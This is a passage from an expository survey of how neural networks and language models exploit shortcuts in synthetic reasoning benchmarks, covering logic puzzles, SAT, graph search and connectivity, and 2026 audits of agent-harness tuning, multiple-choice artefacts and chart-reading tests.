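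The conclusion that some cue will always remain must be true if taken literally, because the answer itself depends on the facts, rules and query. The important question is whether any remaining cue is easy to compute. Parity on uniform strings has no such cue, and the transformers that Butoi and colleagues trained on it learned almost nothing. Removing the cues therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the rule instead.

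Van den Broeck, one of the SimpleLogic researchers, answered "No, already 99% accurate" to the question of whether bigger transformers would solve the problem. He presumably meant that a network that makes so few errors on its training distribution has little left to learn from it, whatever its size. This is an argument about networks trained only on labels rather than a result from experiments with larger ones.

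### Networks that write out the steps

György and colleagues trained two versions of a ten-layer transformer on Rule-Priority puzzles. One answered directly, while the other first wrote out the forward chaining. At each step it listed the known facts, the rule it was applying and the new fact, then added the new fact to the list and repeated the process.

The network that wrote out its steps scored 100% on 2,048 new Rule-Priority puzzles and 99.9% on Label-Priority ones. The network that answered directly did much worse on both, even though the queries had been chosen so that the number of rules did not predict the answer. Removing that cue was therefore not enough, but teaching the steps nearly eliminated the difference between the generators. A network that learns from the label alone can reduce its errors by using anything that predicts the label. The number of rules is little help in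 deciding which fact to write next, and each step is much easier to learn than the whole calculation.

The puzzles were smaller than the originals, with at most 20 properties and 40 rules, and the generator produced new ones throughout training, so the 99.9% is hard to compare with BERT's 57.3%. Comparing the two versions of the network is fairer because everything else was the same. György and colleagues stress that 99.9% is still not exact and want learning methods designed to be right on every input.

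Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, which used harder puzzles that require trial and error. Transformers trained on written traces of the search transferred to puzzles from other generators, but only if those puzzles had a number of variables seen in training. The training data does not always need to include written steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) obtained a step-by-step method by rewarding correct answers on suitable training examples.

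Written steps can also hide a network's dependence on particular words in its training data. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to write out forward chaining on similar puzzles, and kept 100 property names out of the training set. All the networks did well with familiar names, but when even one name in a puzzle was new, the standard transformer ignored it or replaced it with a familiar one.

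Part of the cause lies in how a network stores names. Each name has a list of numbers, its vector, which the network uses both to read the name and to write it. Lazić and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training pulls the vectors of all the unused names together. At each step, the distance between two of them is multiplied by at most

1 − λη + ηr²p,

where η is the size of the training step, λ is the strength of the weight decay, r limits the size of the network's internal signals, and p is the highest probability that the network gives to either name. As the network learns never to write the unused names, p approaches zero and the factor drops below 1. The new names become almost indistinguishable.

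Adding a component that copies names directly from the puzzle let the networks reason about a single new name, provided that training had used enough different names. When every name was new, the networks also needed vectors that stayed fixed or were periodically reset during training. A tester who changed only the generator would have missed the problem, because both SimpleLogic generators use the same 150 adjectives.

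### Satisfiability puzzles and larger models

Researchers have used satisfiability puzzles to look for the same kind of cue in large language models. The solver must decide whether any arrangement meets every condition in a list, such as "Ann is on the blue team or Bob is on the red team". In 3-SAT, where each condition offers three alternatives, random puzzles with few conditions per variable almost always have a solution, and those with many almost never do. The chance is even at about 4.27 conditions per variable. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) found the same pattern in puzzles made of English sentences, with a chance near 50% only in a narrow band of sizes. A tester can avoid the cue without discarding any puzzles by generating them all in that band, but they will then have only one relative size.

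Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, gave five language models random 3-SAT puzzles with up to ten variables. The models had to supply a solution or report that there was none. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 did well on puzzles with very few or very many conditions, but fell to about 10% near the balance point, where about half the puzzles have a solution. Guessing works at the extremes. With ten variables and ten conditions, a random assignment meets all the conditions 26% of the time (0.875¹⁰), and with very many conditions "no solution" is nearly always right. With 43 conditions, near the balance point, a random assignment succeeds only 0.3% of the time, and "no solution" is right only about half the time.

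Puzzles near the balance point are also harder for programs that search properly, so the drop doesn't prove that the models use shortcuts. But the models' accuracy also dipped near the balance point of 2-SAT, where each condition has two alternatives and a fast, reliable method exists.

DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning, did better near the 3-SAT balance point than the other models did on the easy puzzles. It was almost perfect on 2-SAT and on Horn-SAT, whose conditions include rules like those in SimpleLogic. In its written reasoning, it tried values, found conflicts and backtracked, although it sometimes stopped too early or missed a condition. The tests used early-2025 models and small puzzles, but the contrast agrees with the results from György and colleagues.

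Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, show how much a yes-or-no score can hide. They wrote several generators, each producing 2-SAT puzzles with a different structure, and tested seven openly available models. Whenever a model answered yes, they asked it for a solution. The table gives results for two of the models on puzzles with 50 conditions.

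| Structure | Has a solution? | Llama 3.3 70B: right answer | Llama 3.3 70B: valid solution | GPT-OSS-120B: right answer | GPT-OSS-120B: valid solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chain of implications that contradicts itself | never | 11.7% | – | 56.7% | – |
| Variables tied to a few free ones | always | 93.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 8.3% |
| Some variables with forced values | always | 98.3% | 71.7% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
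| Two separate groups and one link | always | 98.3% | 13.3% | 100.0% | 83.3% |

Each generator produces either only solvable puzzles or only unsolvable ones, so a model that always answered yes would score 100% on three generators and 0% on the fourth. Llama came close to this, answering yes to 88.3% of the unsolvable puzzles. GPT-OSS-120B was more discriminating, but on the second kind of puzzle it always recognised that a solution existed and produced one only 8.3% of the time. Grading the proposed solution gives a model no credit for guessing from the puzzle's size, because a program can check the solution against every condition.

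## Graph problems and the choice of training graphs

A SimpleLogic puzzle in which every rule has a single condition is a graph problem. Each property is a vertex, each rule is a directed edge from its condition to its conclusion, and a query is true if a path leads to it from one of the facts. Graphs let a tester control how far a learner has to search. In two studies of such problems, transformers learned a general method from some random graphs and a much weaker rule from others, even though every training label was correct.

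A transformer reads a sequence, so the tester has to write the graph as one. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) lists the edges in random order as pairs of numbers, followed by a start vertex and a goal. The network has to output the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal. For example, with edges 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3, start 8 and goal 6, the answer is 3, because 8→3→6 reaches the goal and 8→4→1 is a dead end. The graphs contain no cycles, and a path to the goal always exists.

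### Lookahead

The distance to the goal is a poor measure of difficulty. If only one edge leaves the start, the next vertex is obvious however far away the goal is. Saparov and colleagues therefore use lookahead, the number of steps a searcher has to take before it has either found the goal or run out of wrong branches. If P is the path to the goal, and S₁, S₂ and so on are the paths from the start that share no other vertex with P, the lookahead is

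L = min(|P|, max |Sᵢ|),

with lengths counted in edges. In the example, the right path and the wrong one both have two edges, so L is 2.

Saparov and colleagues compared three generators. The naive generator arranges the vertices in order and gives each of them parents chosen at random from the earlier vertices (one parent with probability ⅝, and two, three or four with probability ⅛ each). It then shuffles the vertex numbers and picks a start and a goal at random, trying again if no path connects them. It can produce any acyclic graph in which no vertex has more than four parents, but most of its graphs have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and longer lookaheads are exponentially less likely. A network that searches only a step or two ahead will therefore be right most of the time.

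Other training sets have the same gap. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) examines SALSA-CLRS, a benchmark for networks that learn to imitate algorithms. Only 156 of the roughly 60,000 vertices in its 6,000 training graphs are six or more search steps from the start, and none is nine or more steps away. A set of 200 larger graphs built to fill this gap contains 5,751 vertices that are at least nine steps away.

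The star generator copies a design from *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024). Several chains of equal length lead out from the start, and the goal is at the end of one of them. Bachmann and Nagarajan had asked networks to write out the whole path, which created its own shortcut. At each step of training, the network saw the correct path so far, so it could predict every vertex after the first by looking up a single edge. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) explains that the network could therefore learn to search only from predicting the first vertex. Saparov and colleagues instead ask the network for only the first vertex.

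Their balanced generator works as follows:

1. Choose a lookahead L, with every value equally likely, and build a chain of L edges from the start to the goal.
2. Add one or more wrong branches from the start, each L or L + 1 edges long, so that the network can't rule them out early.
3. Add a chain of random length that leads into the start.
4. Add more vertices with random connections, favouring vertices that already have many.

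The first two steps remove the naive generator's easy cue by making long searches as common as short ones. With only these steps, however, the start would be the only vertex without an incoming edge, and every other vertex would have exactly one, so a network could trace the path back from the goal without choosing between edges. Steps 3 and 4 are meant to prevent such shortcuts.

### Testing each network on the other generators' graphs

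Saparov and colleagues trained one six-layer transformer per generator, each on 883 million examples with graphs of up to 41 vertices. They then tested each transformer on new graphs from all three generators, separately for each lookahead.

The network trained on naive graphs had low accuracy at longer lookaheads, including 5, which occurred in its training data. The network trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs but worse on naive ones, possibly because every vertex in a star has at most one parent, so its training data never included several routes into the same vertex. The network trained on balanced graphs was near perfect on all three kinds of graph. It had trained on lookaheads of up to 20, the most that 41 vertices allow, since the start vertex and two branches of 20 use all of them.

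Another network trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads of up to 12. It could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

To find out how the networks searched, Saparov and colleagues altered individual attention weights, which control how much information one position takes from another, and traced which changes affected the answer. In almost all the examples they examined, the results fitted a method they call path merging. The network stores a set of reachable vertices for every vertex at once. If vertex 1 can reach vertex 3, and vertex 3 can reach vertex 5, the next layer can add 5 to the set for vertex 1. The sets can double in size at each layer, so a few layers can cover a long path. An untrained network showed no sign of this method.

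This is stronger evidence of a general method than test scores alone, though Saparov and colleagues accept that the networks may also use other rules on some examples. It also suggests why the second network stopped at 14. The networks often merged smaller sets than they could have, because they had more layers than the training graphs required and training therefore didn't reward merging larger sets.

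Even with good training data, the method was harder to learn on larger graphs. For each maximum graph size, Saparov and colleagues trained 14 eight-layer networks with different random starting weights. After 236 million examples, the share that had learned to solve the training graphs shrank towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, larger networks did not clearly need less training to find the solution. Letting a network write out its search one step at a time made the task easier, but larger graphs were still harder. These networks were small by current standards, and Saparov and colleagues leave open whether much larger ones would behave differently.

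Theory so far covers only part of this. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that training can produce a step-by-step search, but the proof fixes the network's first layer in advance and relies on a set of training examples with a special symmetry.

### Why the easy graphs are still needed

A network trained only on graphs that require a long search may fail to learn the task. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, trained networks on star graphs, giving each network problems of a single depth. A small transformer trained from scratch learned to look three steps ahead but not four. GPT-4o, a much larger pretrained model, reached five after fine-tuning on the task. Language models trained on problems of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Yet some models trained on five-step problems could solve problems of up to eight steps, so they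 could perform longer searches than they could learn directly.

Xu and colleagues argue that the balanced mix works as a curriculum, because a network can learn a method on short searches and then repeat it to solve longer ones. If every training example needs a search of the same long depth, a network gains nothing by getting part of the search right, as with parity. Graphs with short lookaheads therefore encourage a shortcut when they make up nearly all the training set, but help when long searches are equally common.

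### Following paths or counting edges

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, gave their transformers each undirected graph as a table with a row and a column for every vertex. An entry is 1 if an edge joins the two vertices or if they are the same vertex, and 0 otherwise. The transformer reads one row at each position and has to produce a second table showing which pairs of vertices are connected by a path of any length. The output counts as correct only if every entry is right.

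A two-layer transformer was trained on a billion random graphs with 20 vertices, where each possible edge was included with probability 0.08. It was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. But it scored nearly zero on graphs made of two separate chains of ten vertices, and on graphs made of two separate cliques of ten (groups in which every vertex is joined to every other). Adding layers and trying many training settings didn't help.

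Ye and colleagues explain this as a competition between two solutions, one of which follows paths. If A is the input table, entry (i, j) of the matrix power Aᵏ counts the walks of k steps from i to j, where a step may stay in place. The entry is positive exactly when j is at most k steps from i, so a high enough power gives the right answer for every pair.

The other solution uses degree, the number of edges at a vertex. In a random graph, vertices with many edges usually belong to the largest connected part, so two of them are probably connected. In the two cliques, every vertex has nine edges. A rule that predicts a connection between any two high-degree vertices would do so for all 190 pairs, including the 100 whose vertices are in different cliques.

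For the mathematics, Ye and colleagues used a simplified transformer that stores each layer's output separately instead of adding it to the previous ones. They assumed that its weights are never negative and that it treats all vertices alike, whatever their numbers. The first layer's score for a pair then works out as

s(i, j) = a₀Iᵢⱼ + a₁Aᵢⱼ + a₂(A²)ᵢⱼ + b₀ + b₁dᵢ + b₂dⱼ + b₃dᵢdⱼ,

where Iᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are the same vertex and 0 otherwise, and dᵢ is the sum of row i, which is the degree of vertex i plus one. The terms with a's follow paths, and are zero unless the two vertices are at most two steps apart. The terms with b's raise the score of every pair, connected or not.

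### How far each layer can reach

Each layer can triple the distance that the path-following part covers. Suppose every vertex already has information about all vertices within m steps. The layer can link two vertices whose neighbourhoods overlap, and these may be 2m steps apart. The first vertex then copies what the second one knows, which extends another m steps. That makes 3m altogether, so L layers can cover 3ᴸ steps, or 9 for two layers and 27 for three. (L is the number of layers here, not the lookahead.)

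Ye and colleagues proved that an L-layer network of this kind can solve every graph in which no connected pair is more than 3ᴸ steps apart, and they call 3ᴸ the network's capacity. They also proved that, whatever non-negative weights the network has, it will fail on some graph with a connected pair 3ᴸ + 1 steps apart, if the graphs have enough vertices. In experiments that did not restrict the weights, two-layer networks were at least 99% accurate only for pairs up to 9 steps apart, and three-layer networks only for pairs up to 27 steps apart. An ordinary two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 steps.

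The two ends of a ten-vertex chain are nine steps apart, which is within the two-layer transformer's capacity. Ye and colleagues attribute the model's failure on pairs of chains to training graphs that exceeded that capacity.

### How unreachable pairs strengthen the shortcut

Let φ be the probability that the network gives to the answer "connected" for a pair, and let D be the amount by which strengthening the degree part would raise that pair's score. Ye and colleagues show that training weakens the degree part if, averaged over the training graphs,

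Σ D (over unconnected pairs) > Σ D(1 − φ)/φ (over connected pairs),

and strengthens it if the right-hand side is larger.

A connected pair that the network already recognises has φ close to 1, so it contributes almost nothing. If φ is 0.1, the pair counts nine times as much as an unconnected pair with the same D. Early in training, most connected pairs have a low φ, so the degree part grows. Later, the path-following part accounts for the pairs within its reach, so the degree part mostly causes errors on unconnected pairs, and training weakens it.

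Connected pairs beyond the network's capacity prevent this. The path-following part can't raise their scores, so training on them keeps strengthening the degree part, which can. If the whole graph is connected, it has no unconnected pairs to weaken the degree part.

Whether a training graph encourages the shortcut therefore depends on the network as well as the generator. A graph whose most distant connected pair is 15 steps apart would strengthen the degree part in a two-layer network, but a three-layer network could solve it by following paths. The proof doesn't show which side of the inequality is larger for any given training set, so the evidence for the effect in practice has to come from experiments.

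Ye and colleagues retrained the ordinary two-layer transformer only on graphs whose connected nodes were at most nine steps apart. This time it succeeded on the two chains and did better on the two cliques. In a one-layer version of the simplified network, the same restriction brought the path-following part's share of the weights to nearly 100%.

Setting the limit too low also caused problems. The one-layer network has a capacity of three steps, and it did best when the most distant connected pairs in its training graphs were also three steps apart. When they were only two steps apart, it failed to extend the method to longer chains, and when they were four steps apart, it had trouble learning the method at all. This may be why extra layers didn't help the original transformer. Three layers can cover 27 steps, but no two vertices in a 20-vertex graph are more than 19 steps apart, so the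 training set had no examples that needed the network's full capacity.

A few graphs beyond capacity did no harm in the simplified network, which still solved the two chains perfectly when the path-following part made up more than about 90% of its weights. But a minority of such graphs can be enough to do harm. Fewer than 18% of the original 20-vertex graphs can have contained a connected pair more than nine steps apart, based on a count of the possible ten-step shortest paths.

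### What success with well-chosen graphs proves

A network may fail a search task because of its design, its training or its data. The results from the balanced network and the retrained two-layer transformer partly answer which, because they show that a transformer can learn to search, or to decide connectivity, on graphs of the sizes tested. They don't show that a network trained on different data has learned to do so, or that a high score on other graphs is evidence of the same ability.

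NLGraph, a benchmark that tests language models on graph problems, is a good example. In Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, OpenAI's o3-mini found a correct path on 99% of its hard connectivity problems and DeepSeek-R1 on 96%. Those graphs have at least 26 vertices, but they also have many edges, so their paths are short. The average distance in a random graph with N vertices and edge probability p is about

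(ln N − 0.577) / ln(pN) + ½.

With N = 26 and p = 0.3 this gives 1.8 steps, and the lookahead can't be greater than the distance.

Rameshkumar and colleagues then adapted the balanced generator to produce lookaheads from 2 to 800. The same two models did well at short lookaheads, but their accuracy dropped abruptly at roughly 100 to 200, and at shorter ones when the start node had more branches. The models could evidently search much further than NLGraph required, so their scores on it weren't just the result of a shortcut. But those scores didn't show where the models would fail.

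The order of the edges mattered too. Even when the graph was a single chain that the models only had to follow, accuracy fell as the chain got longer if the edges were shuffled. When the prompt listed the edges in path order, every model was nearly perfect, so a generator that didn't shuffle them would have hidden the problem.

Results can also depend on the family of graphs. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained networks on pairs of vertices from one fixed graph, labelled by whether a path leads from the first to the second. The networks never saw the edges and were tested on pairs left out of training. Accuracy was nearly perfect on a grid whose edges all run right or up. A network can solve this task by learning a position for each vertex, since a path exists exactly when the second vertex is neither to the left of the first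 nor below it. Accuracy was about 80% on 100 vertices divided into ten separate chains, where no such simple arrangement works, but it rose to nearly 100% when the chains were longer and supplied more training pairs.

Even a generator built to avoid shortcuts can leave one, as Zhang and colleagues warned with SimpleLogic. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, adapted ProsQA, a task in which the network must identify which of two candidate vertices is reachable from the start. They designed their graphs so that superficial features would predict the answer only about half the time, but found that correct candidates tended to have fewer incoming edges than incorrect ones. This difference came from the original generator.

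To see which networks used this cue, Cheng and Zhang made pairs of graphs that differed only in where one or two irrelevant edges ended. Moving these edges changed how many incoming edges the candidates had, but not the answer. The change strongly affected a network that answered directly and another that first processed six blank "pause" symbols. It had little effect on a network trained to write out the shortest path before answering. But that network used a similar cue to choose its first step, preferring the branch whose first vertex had fewer incoming and more outgoing edges. It was accurate on paths of three to six steps, the lengths used in training, but was the worst of the five networks on paths of seven to twelve.

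Writing out the steps probably helped more in the experiment by György and colleagues because each step needed only facts already in the text. A shortest path leaves out the search that found it, so choosing the first step still requires the full lookahead. Two other networks fed their internal state back in as input for six rounds before answering. The cues affected them less overall, and they did best on the longer paths, although all five networks had trained on the same graphs.

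## Audits of synthetic tasks for language models and agents in 2026

Cheng and Zhang found a cue in their graphs, then needed a separate experiment to find out which networks used it. Three audits from 2026 draw the same distinction for language models, between whether an easily measured feature reveals the answer and whether the system being tested relies on that feature.

The answer is a number calculated from several documents in one task, the missing part of a text in another, and the direction of a price in the third. None of the three tasks involves deciding whether a string belongs to a language. In tasks like these, an artefact may show where to look for the answer without revealing it.

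### Five planted cues

A language model acting as an agent runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its instructions and memory, connects it to search and other tools, and handles its output. A second model can improve the harness by repeatedly editing it and checking the benchmark score, without changing the agent. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harnesses improved this way come to depend on accidental features of the benchmark.

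Syn-Ledger is a synthetic benchmark with 320 tasks. Each task asks for a number, such as the difference between two years' budgets, and supplies twelve ledger documents with six records each. Two documents contain the amounts needed (the evidence). The other ten are distractors, which contain, for example, cancelled records or records for the wrong organisation or year. Each call to open a file shows three records, so reading everything would take 24 calls. The agent is limited to six calls, so it has to choose which records to read.

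Five features help it choose:

| Feature | More common in evidence | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| File name | Short, early in the alphabet | Longer, late in the alphabet |
| Folder depth | Shallow | Deeper |
| Search rank | Early in the results | Later |
| Position of the key records | First three records | Last three records |
| Format | Markdown table | CSV or key–value records |

For each feature, seven eighths of the evidence documents have the version in the middle column, compared with half of the distractors. By the total variation formula, a classifier that saw only one feature could reach a balanced accuracy of 68.75%. The five features together are much more informative. In each block of 32 tasks, at least 24 evidence documents have the middle-column version of all five, compared with only 10 distractors. A document with all five is therefore evidence at least 71% of the time,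 although only one document in six is evidence overall.

Zhu and colleagues also made a neutral version with the same questions, records and answers. In it, each combination of the five features is as common among evidence documents as among distractors, so the features don't help identify which documents to open.

### What the improved harnesses gained

The next table shows scores on 208 tasks that were not used to improve the harnesses, with three attempts at each. The last two columns give the gain over the initial harness in percentage points.

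| Harness | With cues | Neutral | Gain with cues | Gain when neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 81.9% | 15.2% | – | – |
| Meta-Harness | 82.1% | 19.9% | +0.2 | +4.6 |
| HarnessCompass | 80.4% | 14.7% | −1.4 | −0.5 |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.6% | 18.3% | +11.7 | +3.0 |
| Improved on the neutral version | 83.0% | 32.7% | +1.1 | +17.5 |
| CHASE | 87.2% | 38.3% | +5.3 | +23.1 |

The initial harness scored 67 points lower without the cues, even though nobody had tuned it to the benchmark. An agent that opens the first few search results benefits from the cues without having learned anything about them. Balancing the features also makes the tasks longer, because one of the two evidence documents in the neutral version always has its key records in the second half, so the agent needs at least three file-opening calls. With the cues, two calls are enough in three quarters of the tasks.

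Zhu and colleagues therefore compare gains instead of scores. If R is a harness's score with the cues and R₀ its score on the neutral version, the "gain destruction" is

Δ = (R − R₍initial₎) − (R₀ − R₀₍initial₎).

Any loss that the improved and initial harnesses share cancels out. For HarnessEvolve, an existing method, Δ is 8.7 points, about three quarters of its gain, and is positive in all five task types. The method rejects edits that leak particular tasks or lower scores on earlier batches, but neither check catches a cue that appears in every task. HarnessEvolve also had nine rounds of editing in this experiment, against three for the other methods, so its higher score with the cues may partly reflect the extra rounds.

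Gains in percentage points are only roughly comparable here, because the initial harness had 18 points left to gain with the cues and 85 without them. This difference makes a negative Δ, like CHASE's, easier to obtain. It doesn't explain HarnessEvolve's result, because HarnessEvolve gained least where it had the most room to improve.

Zhu and colleagues removed all five cues at once, so the scores don't show which ones the harnesses used. They also wrote five versions that each neutralise a single cue, and five placebo versions that change something irrelevant, such as line endings, trailing spaces or section labels. But they used these only to check the benchmark's construction, by confirming that every answer stayed the same.

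The obvious next experiment would be to run the harnesses on those versions. The placebos would show how much a score moves when nothing useful has changed, and a clearly larger drop after neutralising search rank would suggest that the harnesses rely on that cue. It would also help to test versions with only one cue left in, because when several cues point to the same document, a harness can lose any one of them and still find the document.

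### Counterfactual changes to real benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues propose a method, CHASE, that doesn't need a list of cues. After each round of edits to the harness, a model called the Challenger searches for a counterfactual change, which alters names, layout or order but preserves the question, the answer and the available information. A program checks that these are preserved. If the change removes enough of the harness's gain on fresh tasks, later harnesses must keep their gain under that change too, to within five points. On Syn-Ledger, CHASE led to a higher score on the neutral version than editing the harness directly on that version did, though the agent still got more than 60% of the answers wrong.

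Zhu and colleagues also tried CHASE on OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents. The first improved harness gained 8.2 points, or 8 more correct answers in 98 attempts. The Challenger's hypothesis was that this harness relied on the usual position of units and notes beside tables, and it proposed moving them. The code it wrote instead put the text of each search result, unchanged, into a differently named field labelled as table context. With this change, the harness scored 5.1 points lower than the initial one, and on 24 new questions the change reduced its gain by 14 points.

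When Zhu and colleagues later moved the units and notes as well, this harness's average score didn't change (95% interval −3.9 to +3.7 points). The experiment found a sensitivity to format but no support for the Challenger's explanation, although the new field may already have disrupted any use of position.

Whether such a sensitivity is a shortcut depends on what the harness can rely on in real use. In Zhu and colleagues' example of a multiple-choice test, writing "Answer: C" so that the scorer can read it is legitimate adaptation, but preferring C because the correct answer is often in that position is a shortcut. It is also legitimate for a harness to read a field whose name the real system guarantees.

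Some of the measured losses may be chance. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, the Challenger reversed the order of fields in the tool output and put tags around the problem description. This cut one harness's gain by 16 points on ten tasks, but the same change had raised it by 16 points on a different ten. On FinanceBench, which asks about company filings, the measured losses from the Challenger's three selected changes were 4.4, 12.2 and 6.7 points on the questions it searched with, but −1.6, 9.8 and 0.0 points on new ones. Testing on new questions sensibly guards against picking a lucky result. A placebo run on the same questions would show how large a lucky result can be.

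### A weak signal in reinforcement-learning data

In *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, Xin (2026) looked for an artefact in an existing dataset, GooseReason-0.7M, whereas the artefact in Syn-Ledger was planted deliberately. GooseReason-0.7M contains 700,000 multiple-choice questions for training language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each correct answer. Each question hides a key part of a real text on mathematics, science or programming. The hidden part is the correct option, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. A model might therefore learn to pick the option that sounds human, much as classifiers trained on SNLI learned to rely on the writing habits of crowd workers.

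Xin trained classifiers on five surface statistics of each option, none of which depends on meaning: the share of rare words, the variation in word length, the variation in sentence length, the unpredictability of the characters, and the mix of parts of speech. Xin measured their performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of positives a classifier accepts against the share of negatives it accepts as the acceptance threshold varies.

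AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half. If two correct options score 0.9 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the correct option scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A useless classifier gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. As long as a higher score always means better odds of being correct, no threshold gives a balanced accuracy above the AUROC.

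The AUROC across 315,499 options was 0.562, so the cue is weak but present. If the scores of correct and wrong options are normally distributed with equal variance, choosing the highest-scoring of four options would be right about 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Mathematics (0.584) and science (0.583) were similar, but programming scored 0.416. Xin inspected ten programming questions and found that every wrong option was the correct code with one small change, such as `<` turned into `>`. Near-identical options would explain a result close to 0.5, such as the 0.503 from a simpler classifier, but not 0.416. Options from the same question may have been in both the training and test sets. A flexible classifier that had memorised three wrong options would then give the correct one a low score because it looks almost the same.

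### Did training teach the model to use it?

Xin trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with the same number of questions available to each. One copy trained on the original questions. The other trained on a control set in which another model had reworded every option, right and wrong, so that all the options were machine-written. For programming questions, the rewording changed only variable names, formatting and comments, because a free rewrite might have fixed the deliberate mistakes in the wrong options.

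Xin then tested both on 900 new questions in three versions: the original, one with every option reworded, and one with every option reworded except one wrong one. The "exploitation gap" is the drop in accuracy from the second version to the third.

| Trained on | Original | All reworded | One wrong option restored | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.283 | 0.212 | 0.191 | 0.021 |
| Control data | 0.299 | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.027 |

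The model trained on the original data had no larger gap than the control. Xin concludes that, at least with this amount of training, the model did not use the artefact, even though it was detectable.

The low accuracies weaken that conclusion. Guessing among four options gives 0.25, and both models scored below that on the two versions that determine the gap. In mathematics they got 10% and 12% of the fully reworded questions right, which is too low to be explained by guessing. They may often have failed to give a valid letter within the 16 tokens allowed. Training lasted 60 steps with batches of eight, so each model saw at most 480 of its 3,000 questions. Xin gives no score for the model before training, so it's unclear whether either copy had learned either the shortcut or the intended skill. Testing a model that has barely started to learn the task reveals little about which cues it would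 pick up.

The test was also too small to detect the effect reliably. The two gaps differ by about five questions out of 900. If a model's answers to the different versions vary independently, the standard error of that difference is about 2.7 percentage points, so a true effect of five points in either direction would fit the data. A model that used the cue as well as the classifier does would gain only about six points. In science, the only subject in which both models clearly beat guessing on the fully reworded questions, the model trained on original data had the *larger* gap, 0.063 against 0.050, but that difference of four questions in 300 is also too small to support a conclusion.

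The third version of the test has a more basic problem. Xin expected the restored wrong option to attract a model that prefers authentic text, but a language model wrote that option too. A network that had learned to prefer human writing would therefore not favour it. One that had learned to recognise the original generator's style would avoid it, which could raise the network's accuracy and produce a negative gap. Using a human-written passage as the wrong option would test the idea more directly.

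Comparing two trained models also measures only what training added. Both models lost about seven points when Xin reworded all the options in the original questions. Rewording may have damaged some questions, or the base model may already have favoured the original text, in which case both copies would have used the cue from the start. The initial harness on Syn-Ledger also benefited from cues before any tuning.

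Xin acknowledges that training was short, with only one run per data set, and says that longer training might still produce the shortcut. A repeat would be easier to interpret with a positive control, such as a third model trained on data with a strong planted cue. If that model showed a large gap, a small gap in the other two would be stronger evidence that they had not learned the shortcut.

### Price charts and reweighting

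*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (Wang, 2026) includes positive controls in its test of whether models that accept images can read candlestick charts, which show how a price moved in each period. The background charts contain no information about whether the price will rise or fall. Other charts contain an injected pattern that implies a direction under the benchmark's rules, such as a price breaking out of its range on high trading volume. Each injected chart has a partner that differs only in the pattern, so a model that understands the pattern should change its forecast in the implied direction.

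A classifier can tell injected charts from background charts with an AUROC of 0.933, using general properties of the price history. This signal is far stronger than the one in GooseReason, but it does not separate rises from falls. The seven models Wang tested also had no training on the benchmark, so they could not have learned the artefact from its labels. The artefact could still affect their responses, for instance if they treat unusual-looking charts differently.

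Wang's remedy is to give more weight to injected charts that look ordinary. Let X be the recorded properties of a chart and e(X) the estimated probability that a chart with those properties is an injected one. Each pair then gets the weight

w(X) = 1 − e(X).

A pair whose background almost reveals its group, with e(X) = 0.95, gets a weight of 0.05, and one with e(X) = 0.4 gets a weight of 0.6. This method, called overlap weighting, gives more weight to charts that could have come from either group. It reduces precision, so for most models the 351 weighted pairs carried about as much information as 208 equally weighted ones.

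The models moved their forecasts in the right direction in 43% to 51% of pairs before reweighting and 41% to 51% after, counting ties as half. The best positive control, a model trained on the injected patterns, reached 91% without reweighting, so the other models didn't fail because the task is unsolvable. Wang's description of the finding as stable is fair for the pairs, but reweighting lowered the AUROC for predicting the injected direction from about 0.5 to between 0.31 and 0.34. The models still hadn't recovered the patterns, but their results on individual charts clearly depended on how the backgrounds were weighted.

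Reweighting can't remove the artefact's effect by itself. Wang writes the difference between a model's responses to the two charts in a pair as

D = ζ(X) + a(X) + noise,

where ζ(X) is the response to the pattern and a(X) the part due to the artefact. The weighted average of D estimates the average of ζ(X) + a(X) over ordinary-looking charts. It equals the response to the pattern only if a(X) averages zero over those charts. This holds if the artefact affects both charts in a pair equally, so that it cancels, but an edit that left its own visual trace would break the assumption. A tester could instead make a comparison on ordinary charts that measures a(X), and subtract it.

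The weights also can't correct for properties that a model might use but Wang didn't record. The method needs some overlap, because if the recorded properties identified every injected chart with certainty, e(X) would be 1 for all of them and every weight would be zero.
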